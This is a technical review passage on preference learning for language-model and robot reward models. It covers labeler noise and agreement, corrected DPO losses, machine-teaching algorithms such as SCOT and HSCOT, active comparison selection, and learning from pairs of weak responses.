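Uneven attention can produce the wrong ranking even when the majority label for every pair is correct. In an example from Xing, A is better than B, and B is better than C. People prefer A to B and A to C 60% of the time each, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time because that difference is easy to see. A Bradley–Terry learner that sees each pair equally often treats B's lopsided wins over C as a sign of a large gap between them, and ranks B above A. The distortion may be slight in practice. In 15,001 votes on chatbots, Xing found that no single set of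 scores could account for the win rates, but the best set lost only 0.0034 bits per vote.

### Close decisions without random error

A decision maker can also reveal the strength of a preference without making random errors. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) consider an emergency doctor who is unsure which patients are having heart attacks. The doctor treats a patient whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c, where c reflects how bad it is to treat someone needlessly compared with missing a real case. An observer who knows the probabilities can find c by finding the probability at which the doctor starts treating patients.

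To estimate c to within ε with a chance of failure of at most δ, the observer needs no more than

log(2/δ) / (p_c × ε)

decisions, rounded up, where p_c is the density of cases close to the threshold. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then p_c = 1, and 74 decisions locate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the figure is 738. If every patient is clearly ill or clearly well, no number of decisions is enough, because doctors with very different values of c would all act in the same way.

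This doctor is perfectly consistent but uncertain about the patient's condition. Laidlaw and Russell doubt that random error is a good model of such decisions, since a doctor does not occasionally decline to treat an obvious heart attack. Their result supports learning from close calls and does not assume that the labeler follows the Bradley–Terry model.

### Response times and graded answers

People tend to take longer over close decisions, so response times partly indicate how strong a preference is. Xing analyzed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The average response took 2.2 seconds when the two were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the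 size of the difference, which is still very little. Judging angles is also a simpler task than judging chatbot answers.

*ResponseRank* (2025) and *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) both use response times to train reward models on less data. But people also slow down for reasons unrelated to preference. The second paper's method is designed so that small mistakes in its model of response times do not bias the reward it learns.

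A simpler approach is to ask labelers how much better one answer is, and many datasets let them choose slightly, moderately or significantly. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, treat these grades as intervals of the difference in reward between the two answers. They learn the boundaries from the data, whereas earlier methods set them by hand. On new comparisons, their models predict the grade to within one level about 85% of the time.

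### How often labelers agree

Nobody can measure accuracy directly without knowing the target preference, so researchers usually report agreement. If two labelers have the same target, the same accuracy q and independent errors, they agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

Two labelers who are each 75% accurate at choosing between two responses agree only 62.5% of the time if their errors are independent. Differences in taste lower agreement even when nobody makes a mistake, and shared biases raise it.

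Reported rates depend heavily on the task. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who judged which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed 56% of the time. By the formula, that corresponds to 67% accuracy, though persuasiveness may not have a right answer. At the other extreme, nine people rated 300 chatbot responses for *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), and their scores had an average correlation of 0.967. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) collected five ratings for each item, and all five matched on about a quarter of the items.

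AI judges often agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, an AI judge matched the human majority 72% of the time. This isn't directly comparable to the 56%, because a majority's judgment is more stable than one person's. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) found 86.7% agreement between people and an AI judge on a yes-or-no question about whether a response broke a given rule.

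Raw agreement rates can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by setting chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared AI judges with the majority view of three experts on 100 samples. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the experts 75.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44, while Gemini-2.5-Pro agreed 73.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.27.

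A disagreement may also be mild. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), a person and an AI judge, both allowed to declare ties, disagreed on 36 of 100 pairs but picked opposite winners on only three. On the other 33, one declared a tie and the other picked a winner.

### Training on deliberately corrupted labels

Researchers measure the effect of labeling errors by reversing some of the labels in a dataset and training on the result. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with two small open models and two datasets, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues (HH) and summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR). They used each reward model to pick the best of 20 answers from the starting model, and had each DPO model write its own answers. The figures below show how often GPT-5, as the judge, preferred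 these answers to the starting model's usual ones, with 50% meaning no improvement from training.

| Training | Model | Data | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Llama-3.2-3B | HH | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Reward model | Llama-3.2-3B | TL;DR | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Reward model | Qwen-3-1.7B | HH | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Reward model | Qwen-3-1.7B | TL;DR | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% |
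| DPO | Llama-3.2-3B | HH | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| DPO | Llama-3.2-3B | TL;DR | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| DPO | Qwen-3-1.7B | HH | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| DPO | Qwen-3-1.7B | TL;DR | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |

Label accuracy matters. Flipping 20% of the labels lowers scores by an average of 4 points for reward models and 7 for DPO, and flipping another 20% lowers each by about 10 more. Other experiments have found larger losses. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) cites a 2024 result by Gao, Alon and Metzler in which a 10-point increase in the share of flipped labels cut the win rate by 30%.

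Still, the win rates fall much less steeply than the information per label. If the original labels were all correct, flipping 20% of them would reduce the information in an evenly split comparison from 1 bit to 0.28 bits, and flipping 40% would reduce it to 0.03. Large datasets can make up for much of this loss. Under the law Aouad and colleagues propose, cutting 300,000 comparisons to 30,000 would reduce the gain from training by only about 10%.

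Random flips also don't change which response is preferred. If the labels for a pair would otherwise all favor one response, flipping a share η of them lowers the learner's best estimate of that response's winning probability to 1 − η. The reward gap shrinks to 1.4 logits at 20% flips and 0.4 at 40%, but the same response stays ahead. The damage comes from fitting a limited dataset too closely. Wang and colleagues point out that the labels with the most influence on the standard loss are often wrong.

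Several losses try to correct for this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of DPO for a known flip rate ε:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the given label − ε × loss for the reversed label] / (1 − 2ε)

On average, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels. When 20% of labels are flipped, the correction multiplies the loss on the recorded label by 1.33 and the loss on the opposite label by −0.33. At 40%, the multipliers are 3 and −2, so the corrected loss becomes more erratic as the noise grows. At 50%, the correction would require dividing by zero, and the labels carry no information about which response was preferred.

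Wang and colleagues propose a loss that gives little weight to labels that conflict strongly with the model's predictions. It raised the average win rate of Llama-3.2-3B from 71.4% with DPO to 85.9%. Much of that gain also appeared when no labels were deliberately flipped, perhaps because the original datasets already contain many errors.

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, try to learn from wrong labels. Their method treats each label as correct, reversed or a tie, depending on how strongly the model being trained agrees with it, and learns the opposite preference from labels that look reversed. After training on data with 30% of the labels flipped, a 1.5-billion-parameter model won 62% of comparisons against one trained by ordinary DPO on the unflipped data. Models trained with five other noise-tolerant methods won between 27% and 57%. The test used only 80 prompts, so differences of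 a few points mean little.

Correcting existing human labels can help too. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the labels that conflicted with its model's predictions, which made up 25% of one dataset and 20% of another. Training with DPO on the edited data gave better results in both cases. Presumably the reversals fixed more errors than they introduced.

Labeling errors may harm a reward model or policy without lowering its accuracy on held-out comparisons. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), one variant of DPO predicted test labels slightly better as the experimenters added noise, but its answers won less often.

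### When errors depend on the pair

Most of these experiments flip labels at random, but people make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. In the simplest case, a labeler errs mainly when two answers are close in quality. Wang and colleagues imitated this by flipping labels more often when a reward model gave both answers similar scores. With 40% of labels flipped this way, Qwen-3-1.7B trained by DPO on the dialogues won 56.4% of comparisons, against 58.2% with random flips. Errors on close pairs did about as much harm as random ones, even though choosing the slightly worse of two similar answers is a smaller mistake.

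Such errors weaken the argument for using the closest pairs. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) finds in theory and in controlled tests that training can tolerate moderate noise when preferred and rejected answers are well separated. When they are not, reliable results require far more samples. The Fisher information formula already accounts for errors on close pairs, but only those that a Bradley–Terry labeler would make. If people just guess on hard pairs, the formula overstates how informative their labels are.

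Errors that follow a feature of the answers are more dangerous. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels based on response length, which made shorter answers look better. Once these flips reached 20%, Dr.DPO, a method designed to tolerate noise, did worse than ordinary DPO. Such errors are hard to distinguish from a real preference for brevity. In the two-attribute example, they would look like a lower θ.

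## Choosing comparisons and feedback types to pin down a reward

Besides comparing two options, someone training a robot can demonstrate a task, correct the robot's attempt or press an emergency stop. If the reward is a weighted sum of features and the person makes no errors, each of these amounts to one or more comparisons. A teacher can therefore choose among types of feedback in much the same way as among pairs of options.

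### How feedback constrains the weights

Suppose a robot follows a route across a grid, and each cell has features, such as whether it contains lava. Adding up the features along the route, with later steps usually counting for less, gives a vector Φ. The route's total reward is w·Φ, where w lists the weights. If someone prefers route 1 to route 2, then

w·(Φ₁ − Φ₂) ≥ 0

Each preference rules out the weights on one side of a plane through the origin, and the remaining weights form the feasible region. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number never reverses a preference, so the region is a cone with its tip at the origin. Researchers measure its size by how much of a unit ball it fills.

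The types of feedback differ in which routes they compare:

| Feedback | Preferred route | Rejected route | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either of two routes | The other one | One |
| Correction | The corrected route | The robot's own route from the same start | One |
| Emergency stop | Staying where the robot halted | Continuing along the same route | One |
| Demonstration | The demonstrated route | Every other route from the same start | Many |

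### Behavioral equivalence classes

Demonstrations cannot identify w exactly, because many weight vectors lead to the same behavior. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore aim only to identify the behavioral equivalence class of the teacher's policy, which is the set of all weight vectors for which that policy is optimal. A learner that settles on any member of this class will perform as well as the teacher, unless it picks a trivial one such as all zeros, which makes every policy optimal.

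The class is also the solution to a set of linear inequalities. In every state s, the policy's action a must do at least as well as each alternative b:

w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

Here μ(s, a) is the expected discounted total of the features if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows the policy.

In a grid of two rows and three columns, similar to one that Brown and Niekum use, the exit is in the top left corner, the cell to its right is gray, and the other cells are white. From the top right corner, the robot can reach the exit by crossing the gray cell or by going around through the three white cells in the bottom row. If the optimal policy goes around, then, ignoring discounting, the penalty for the gray cell must be at least three times the penalty for a white one. White cells must also carry some penalty, or the robot would have no reason to head for the exit. These two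 constraints define the equivalence class.

A demonstration that starts in the top right corner establishes both constraints. One that starts in the middle of the bottom row and goes left and then up shows only that a gray cell's reward is no higher than a white cell's, because the route through the gray cell is just as long. Both demonstrations are optimal, but after the second the learner might still think that the two colors have the same reward.

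### Teaching by set cover

An earlier algorithm, by Cakmak and Lopes, repeatedly picked the demonstration that shrank the feasible region most. Brown and Niekum found that estimating the region's volume by random sampling is unreliable when there are many features. They also found that demonstrating two equally good actions forces an exact equality, which flattens the region to zero volume even though many weight vectors remain.

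Their own algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), treats teaching as a set-cover problem instead of measuring volume. It computes the teacher's optimal policy, finds the inequalities that define its equivalence class, and uses linear programming to remove any that follow from the others. It then simulates demonstrations from every starting point and lists the inequalities that each would establish. Finally, it greedily picks demonstrations until they cover every inequality. At every stage, the chosen demonstrations cover at least 63% as many inequalities as the best possible set of the same size.

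On 20 random 9×9 grids with eight features, SCOT chose an average of 17 state–action pairs, and the learner then took a wrong action in 0.7% of states. The most thorough version of the volume method stopped after about eight pairs, which left the learner wrong in 18.6% of states. SCOT took about a second per grid, while the volume method took nearly three hours.

### Which type of feedback is most informative

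*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* extends equivalence classes to all four types of feedback and compares how much each shrinks the feasible region. On a small grid with two features, five random demonstrations shrank the region most, followed by five comparisons, five corrections and five emergency stops. Demonstrations remained the most effective at every budget up to 20, where comparisons nearly matched them. This test counts a demonstration as one query, even though it supplies many constraints and may take a person much longer than a comparison.

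With unlimited feedback, comparisons leave the smallest region, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. Larian, Belsare and colleagues found the same order in an earlier study, *Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards*. Comparisons come first almost by definition, because each of the other types compares two particular routes, so a complete set of comparisons includes all of their constraints. It also ranks bad routes against each other, which demonstrations of the best route never do. A robot that can always take the best route doesn't need those rankings, but they may matter in another environment where that route is blocked.

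### What one environment cannot teach

Some ambiguity remains however much feedback the learner gets. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching* proves this for two environments that share the same features and true weights. Suppose the second environment contains a feature difference that is not a linear combination of differences from the first. Then some direction u is perpendicular to every feature difference in the first environment but not to every one in the second. Adding a multiple of u to the true weights changes nothing in the first environment, but a large enough multiple with the right sign reverses a preference in the second. A learner that has seen only the first environment therefore cannot tell the two sets of weights apart.

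The two-attribute labeler is an example if the weights no longer have to add up to 1. Let the true weights be 21/32 on A and 11/32 on B, and suppose that every available pair trades A for B one for one. Adding 1/4 to both weights leaves the advantage in each of these pairs unchanged, so no number of them can show which set of weights is right. But in a pair where one option gains 3 points on A and loses 5 on B, that option's advantage changes from 0.25 to −0.25.

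An environment can also give some information about every direction and still leave a wide feasible region. The same paper samples 200 layouts of a 2×3 grid and works out what all the optimal demonstrations in each would reveal about the weights. Some layouts narrow the weights to a thin wedge, while others, typically those with more gray cells, leave a much larger region.

### Choosing environments, then feedback

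The paper's algorithm, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), extends SCOT to many environments and all four types of feedback. The teacher knows the true weights and the layout of every training environment. HSCOT then works in three steps:

1. List every constraint that any available piece of feedback could establish in any training environment, and remove duplicates. This list is the constraint universe.
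2. Choose the environment that offers the most constraints, then the one that adds the most new ones, until the chosen environments offer the whole universe between them.
3. Within those environments, choose the piece of feedback that establishes the most constraints, then the one that adds the most new ones, until nothing is missing.

The experiments used a 6×6 grid world and a task in which the robot has to reach a goal without touching lava. For each task, the experimenters generated 50 environments with the same reward weights but different layouts. They taught the learner in 40 of them, tested it in the other 10, and repeated the procedure with 10 random seeds. A baseline received the same amount of feedback, drawn uniformly at random. The measure was regret, the amount of reward the learned policy loses compared with the optimal one.

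In the grid world, HSCOT achieved zero regret in the held-out environments with every type of feedback. The paper reports near-zero regret in the lava task, but emergency stops may be an exception. Maps of the 50 lava environments show an average regret of 0.188 after HSCOT teaching with stops, against zero for each of the other types. Random feedback left some regret in every case and covered only a small fraction of the constraint universe. Demonstrations needed the fewest environments, about four in the grid world and five or six in the lava task, where emergency stops needed 12.

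Among the random baselines, emergency stops did better than comparisons in the lava task, although comparisons are more informative in theory. Lava has by far the largest weight, −8, and the stops tended to come just before the robot entered it. Two randomly chosen routes rarely differ in whether they touch lava, so most random comparisons gave no information about the lava weight. The choice of examples can therefore matter more than the type of feedback.

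All these results assume an expert who never makes mistakes. A small teaching set is especially vulnerable to errors because it has no redundant labels to contradict a wrong one. When two comparisons teach θ = 21/32, for example, a wrong label at threshold 5/8 leaves the learner with the ten values below it, and nothing in the data reveals the error. The HSCOT paper leaves noisy human feedback to future work.

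### Choosing questions without knowing the target

HSCOT beat random feedback partly because the teacher already knew the true reward. A learner doesn't know the reward, but it can use what it has learned so far to choose its next question. Brown and Niekum used SCOT as a benchmark for such learners. On 100 random 10×10 grids, a learner that asked for demonstrations where its policy risked losing the most reward came close to SCOT, while one that asked in the states where it was least sure of the right action ended up doing no better than one that asked at random.

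The simplest rule for choosing comparisons is volume removal, in which the learner picks the pair for which even the less informative answer would eliminate as much of the feasible region as possible. Stanford's lecture slides describe a simulated car that learned this way. It drove erratically before any questions, stayed in its lane after 30 questions and avoided collisions after 70.

Volume removal favors questions whose two answers are equally likely, which is a problem when people make errors. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) shows that the method can produce pairs of robot movements that are almost indistinguishable. These pairs meet the criterion because the learner cannot predict which movement the person will choose, but the person cannot choose reliably either.

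*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) points out that choosing the pair with the highest information gain favors questions that the learner cannot predict but the person can easily answer. This is because information gain subtracts the person's own uncertainty from the learner's uncertainty about the answer.

Suppose two pairs both have a threshold of 1/2, but one has 2 points at stake in total and the other has 20. Before any labels, the learner considers both answers equally likely for each pair, so volume removal ranks the pairs equally. If the labeler follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, a label yields 0.06 bits of information on average for the 2-point pair and 0.76 for the 20-point pair.

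D-optimal design, which builds on Fisher information, also takes into account what the learner has already asked. The value of a new pair with feature difference z is

log(1 + p(1 − p) zᵀΣz)

where p is the predicted chance that the labeler picks the first option, and Σ is the covariance matrix that describes the learner's current uncertainty about the weights. The term zᵀΣz is the learner's uncertainty about the difference in reward between the two options. Suppose it is 4 and p = 1/2. The first label is then worth log 2, or 0.69. It also halves the uncertainty in that direction, so asking again is worth only 0.41. A pair that tests an unrelated and equally uncertain combination of weights is still worth 0.69, so the rule spreads its questions across directions.

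Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that this rule makes the learner ask some unnecessary questions. If the learner is confident that one response is between 2 and 6 points better than another, the preference is settled even though the range is wide, while a much narrower range from −0.2 to 0.3 leaves it open. Under their rule, the learner asks about the pair whose range extends furthest past zero on both sides.

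The savings can be large when a few pairs are much closer than the rest. Suppose 100 pairs each test a different weight, 99 of the weights are 1, and the last is 0.1. A rule that considers only the width of each range gives every pair roughly as many labels as the hardest one needs, on the order of 100/0.1², or 10,000, in total. Zhao and Jun's rule needs on the order of 100 + 1/0.1², or 200. (Both figures leave out constants and logarithms.)

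Zhao and Jun also tested their rule on Anthropic's dialogue data, training a linear reward model on features from a small language model. D-optimal design did well early on and then fell behind, while always asking about the closest pair started slowly and caught up. Their rule gave more accurate predictions of held-out preferences than either. It was also usually ahead when the reward models were used to pick the best of eight responses, but some differences were within the margin of error.

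Querying only close pairs can backfire. In a synthetic test, 40 of the 100 pairs were close and shared a direction apart from their small differences in reward. A learner that always queried the closest pair used its labels on those 40, and its predictions for many of the easy pairs remained uncertain. It did far worse than all the other methods, including random selection.

### How many labels selection saves

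For language models, estimates of the reduction in labels from choosing comparisons range from tenfold to none. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest reduction. Its method samples 16 responses to each prompt from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. One hundred small networks attached to a shared reward model predict which response would win in each possible pair, and the method requests a label for the pair on which their predictions vary most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched a conventional RLHF pipeline that used 200,000.

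In one example, the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative. The least useful pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most useful was "positive" and "Neutral." The answers in the first pair differ only in wording, so labeling them would not help determine which answer is right.

The choice of pairs accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The conventional pipeline collected all its responses from the original model, while the new method updated the model after every 64 labels and drew fresh responses from it. The new method also added a small positive term to the training signal, which kept performance from collapsing. Updating the model this way with random pairs did much better than the conventional pipeline, and choosing the pairs improved results further. Asghari and colleagues put the savings in earlier work on active selection at two- to fivefold.

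The labeler in these experiments was another reward model that chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, exactly as the learner assumed. Savings could be smaller with real people. The thousandfold saving that Asghari and colleagues project at a million labels is extrapolated from much smaller runs.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) found almost no benefit from actively selecting which pairs of responses to compare. They trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO, drawing fresh responses from the model as it learned. Active selection did not consistently raise win rates over random pairs, and each round took about 20 times as long. They suggest that responses from a well-trained model are already varied enough for random pairs to work well.

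Their selection rule may be part of the reason. It picks the prompts on which the model's responses are most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest difference in DPO's implicit reward. The model is already confident about those pairs, so their labels probably teach it little, according to both Fisher information and Zhao and Jun's argument. The result is good evidence against this rule, but it doesn't show that every form of selection fails.

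The rule did help in one situation. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to be harmless, some runs with random pairs badly damaged the model's general abilities. With one judge, average benchmark accuracy fell by 9.6 points with random pairs and did not fall with active selection.

### What knowing the target adds

With error-free labels, a teacher who knows the target can need far fewer comparisons than a learner choosing its own questions. The advantage can be smaller when labels are noisy, because even a teacher who knows which pairs are decisive needs many labels on them before the errors average out. A learner that has collected some labels also has a fair idea of which pairs are close.

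Zhao and Jun work out how someone who knew the target would divide the labels among the pairs, then give an algorithm that approximates this division from the learner's current estimates. Apart from logarithmic factors, the main term in its label count is within a constant factor of the minimum that any reliable method needs. The constant depends on how lopsided the choices are. It is below 1 if no pair's log odds exceed 1, and about 19 if they go up to 5. The algorithm also needs extra labels for its initial exploration.

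A teacher who knows the target can tell when the learner has seen enough, but a learner has to estimate it. Larian and colleagues compared two stopping rules, one based on how uncertain the learner is about the weights and the other on how much reward its policy might be losing. The rule based on lost reward was more reliable. This makes sense because weights in the same behavioral equivalence class lead to the same behavior, so the learner doesn't need to tell them apart.

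### When the pool lacks the right pairs

Knowing the target doesn't help if the pairs needed to teach it are missing. Zhao and Jun prove a version of the one-environment result for noisy labels. If the options in every labeled pair are the same along some direction, changing the weights in that direction doesn't affect the probability of any label, but it can reverse the preference in a pair outside the set. The rate of Bradley–Terry errors normally indicates how strong a preference is, but it gives no information about the weights in that direction.

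Where the comparisons leave the reward undetermined, the learner uses its own default. Suppose again that every pair trades A for B one for one, and that the labeler always prefers the option with more of A. A maximum-margin learner picks the shortest weight vector that fits the labels, which puts equal and opposite weights on A and B. B therefore gets a negative weight, even though every label is correct and the labeler's true weight on B is 11/32. If A is thoroughness and B is brevity, a chatbot trained on this reward would pad its answers.

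The remedy is to add new kinds of pairs, which can come from new environments for a robot, as in HSCOT, or from new prompts or responses for a language model. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) criticizes the common practice of collecting preferences once, from fixed models, because the data cannot adapt to what the learner still has to learn. Generating candidates is often much cheaper than labeling them, so a developer can start with a large pool. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) collects many unlabeled trajectory pairs, then uses D-optimal design to choose which ones to send to the labeler.

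Fresh responses may still not include the right pairs. Asghari and colleagues sample each word or word fragment from the model's five most likely options, which makes the 16 responses more varied than always taking the most likely one would. But if the model never writes a short answer to a certain kind of question, researchers can't learn from the resulting pairs whether people would prefer one.

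## Which response pairs teach a language model

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that preference tuning on two weak responses can improve a stronger language model if one response is reliably better than the other. The delta is the difference in quality between the two. Developers often take the preferred responses from the strongest model they can afford, so that the learner sees better answers than its own, but Geng and colleagues argue that this is often unnecessary.

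### Learning from two weak answers

In their simplest experiment, Geng and colleagues measured an answer's quality by its number of bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, writes 5.9 headings per answer on average. They trained it with DPO to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two. They also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers without comparing them to others.

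| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate responses with three headings reduced the number of headings it used toward three. When it was instead trained on a comparison that favored the response with more headings, it learned that more are better and eventually turned nearly every word into a heading.

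The same pattern appears with general quality, but the effect is much smaller. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. Its average score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own answers instead lowered the score to 62.7, and training it to prefer the smaller model's answers lowered it to 63.2.

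### A recipe without a strong model

Geng and colleagues ran a realistic test using Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe for training chatbots. Tülu 3's developers had many models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, respond to 271,000 prompts, and paid about $10,000 to have GPT-4o score the responses. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model but took all the preferred responses from one small model and all the rejected ones from an even smaller model in the same family, without anyone judging the individual pairs.

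| Preference data | Preferred model's own score | Learner's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The scores are averages over eleven benchmarks. The 0.4-point lead over the original data is too small to mean much, but it is striking that such an inexpensive dataset did as well. When GPT-4o relabeled the best of the small-model datasets, it preferred the larger model's response in 80.5% of pairs. Although GPT-4o read both responses, training on its labels gave a score of 62.9, no better than training on labels based only on model size.

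Olmo 3's developers later used this method with Qwen 3 32B and 0.6B. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that training their model to imitate more of the larger model's reasoning made it worse, while training it to prefer that reasoning to the smaller model's helped. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the preference stage raised the score on the AIME 2025 mathematics exam from 66.2 to 70.7 but lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 83.9 to 80.6.

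### How large the gap has to be

Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated 10,000 responses from each model from 1 to 5. The learner's score rose with the average rating gap between preferred and rejected responses until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then leveled off. The original Tülu 3 data fit the same curve.

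The quality of the preferred responses mattered mainly when it was low. Responses from Qwen 1.5B, which is much weaker than the learner, helped less than the size of the gap would suggest. Once the preferred model was about as good as the learner, better responses added little. DPO with preferred responses from the 3B model even beat imitation of the 72B model. (The learner had already imitated answers from people and GPT-4o, so it may have had little left to gain from imitation.)

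Two datasets made the learner worse. In both, the preferred responses came from the 72B model, and the rejected ones came from the 32B model in one dataset and the 14B model in the other. During training, the learner became less likely to write either response. DPO permits this because its loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other, so the loss can fall when both probabilities drop, as long as the rejected response's drops further. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the learner's own, because training then discourages good behavior.

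### Why two weak models can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for linear classifiers, which sort points into two classes by a weighted sum of their coordinates. If the points spread evenly in all directions, a classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between its weights and the correct ones:

accuracy = 1 − angle / 180°

Suppose the learner is 80% accurate, which puts its weights 36° from the correct direction. Two weaker classifiers are 70% and 60% accurate, so their weights are 54° and 72° off. Scaled to length 1, these weights are c and r, respectively. Training the learner to prefer the 70% classifier's labels to the 60% classifier's moves its weights, on average, in the direction c − r. The components of c and r in the correct direction are cos 54° = 0.59 and cos 72° = 0.31, so c − r still has a component of 0.28 in that direction.

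The rest of c − r consists of the two classifiers' errors. In a high-dimensional space, these errors are usually almost perpendicular to the learner's own, so they rarely make its mistakes worse. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly drawn pairs with these accuracies can improve the learner.

The theorem guarantees an improvement but not a large one. If the errors are exactly perpendicular, stopping at the best point in this example raises accuracy only from 80% to 80.2%. Training past that point eventually lowers it to 57%, because the learner's weights end up pointing along c − r. The theorem explains how weak data can help at all, but not why the learner in the Tülu 3 experiment gained six points.

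The method should fail when the preferred model differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the chatbot's existing error. For example, if a chatbot is already too wordy and the preferred model is wordier than the rejected one, training makes the chatbot even wordier.

### When the preferred answer is wrong

In mathematics, the obvious way to build a pair is to prefer a correct solution to an incorrect one. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model being trained learns from the correctness of the final answer. They had Nemotron-4B, a reasoning model, solve 3,500 problems, then trained the larger Nemotron-8B on pairs with all four combinations of correct and incorrect solutions.

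All four combinations of correct and incorrect solutions in the preference pairs raised the learner's average on seven mathematics benchmarks, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Even training it to prefer incorrect solutions to correct ones helped. Preferring correct solutions to incorrect ones worked best, and preferring one incorrect solution to another worked worst. On science questions and other topics outside the training data, the four combinations scored between 56.6% and 57.3%. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning, not from the final answer.

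The differences are too small to rank the four combinations with much confidence. The average gives each 30-question AIME exam as much weight as all 1,319 school-level word problems in GSM8K. Given the number of questions and answers per benchmark, chance variation in a model's answers could give the average a standard deviation of up to 0.7 points. The standard deviation of the difference between two models could be up to 1 point, nearly as much as the spread between the four combinations.

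The gains over the starting model are also uncertain. All four are measured against the same baseline, so if its measured score was low by chance, all four gains are inflated. Lee and colleagues kept the best checkpoint from each run, and if they chose it using the same benchmarks, that favors the trained models. Reversing the labels hurt performance in Geng and colleagues' experiments, so a gain from preferring wrong solutions needs an explanation. Perhaps any training on these solutions helps a little. A fifth dataset with random labels would test that.

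In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained on pairs in which the preferred solution came from s1-32B, a stronger reasoning model, and the rejected one from its smaller version, s1-3B. An AI judge rated each solution on five aspects of its reasoning, and they selected the pairs with the largest gaps on each aspect. Training on the best 5,000 pairs worked about as well as training on all 16,500. On the harder mathematics benchmarks, the full set gave a score of 60%, and the selected sets came within 0.65 points of that. These small differences support the claim that the extra pairs added little, but they don't show that the selection helped, because 5,000 random pairs might have done just as well.

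Step coherence, meaning whether each step follows from the one before, was the most consistent basis for selecting pairs. But 87% of the 1,000 pairs with the largest gaps in step coherence were also in the top 1,000 for gaps in the coherence of the overall strategy, so the experiment can barely distinguish their effects.

### How good the preferred answer has to be

A pair with a wider gap usually also has a better preferred response. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two effects. They started from the same 8-billion-parameter model as the Tülu 3 experiment and scored several responses to each prompt with a reward model. They then built datasets in which either the quality of the preferred responses or the gap varied while the other stayed roughly constant. The table shows the effect on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that corrects for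 answer length.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Better preferred responses | Gap of about 3.5 | +8.7 |
| Better preferred responses | Gap of about 1.4 | +7.1 |
| Gap widened from 1.9 to 3.5 | Preferred responses | +1.4 |
| Gap widened from 1.3 to 4.5 | Preferred responses | +0.8 |

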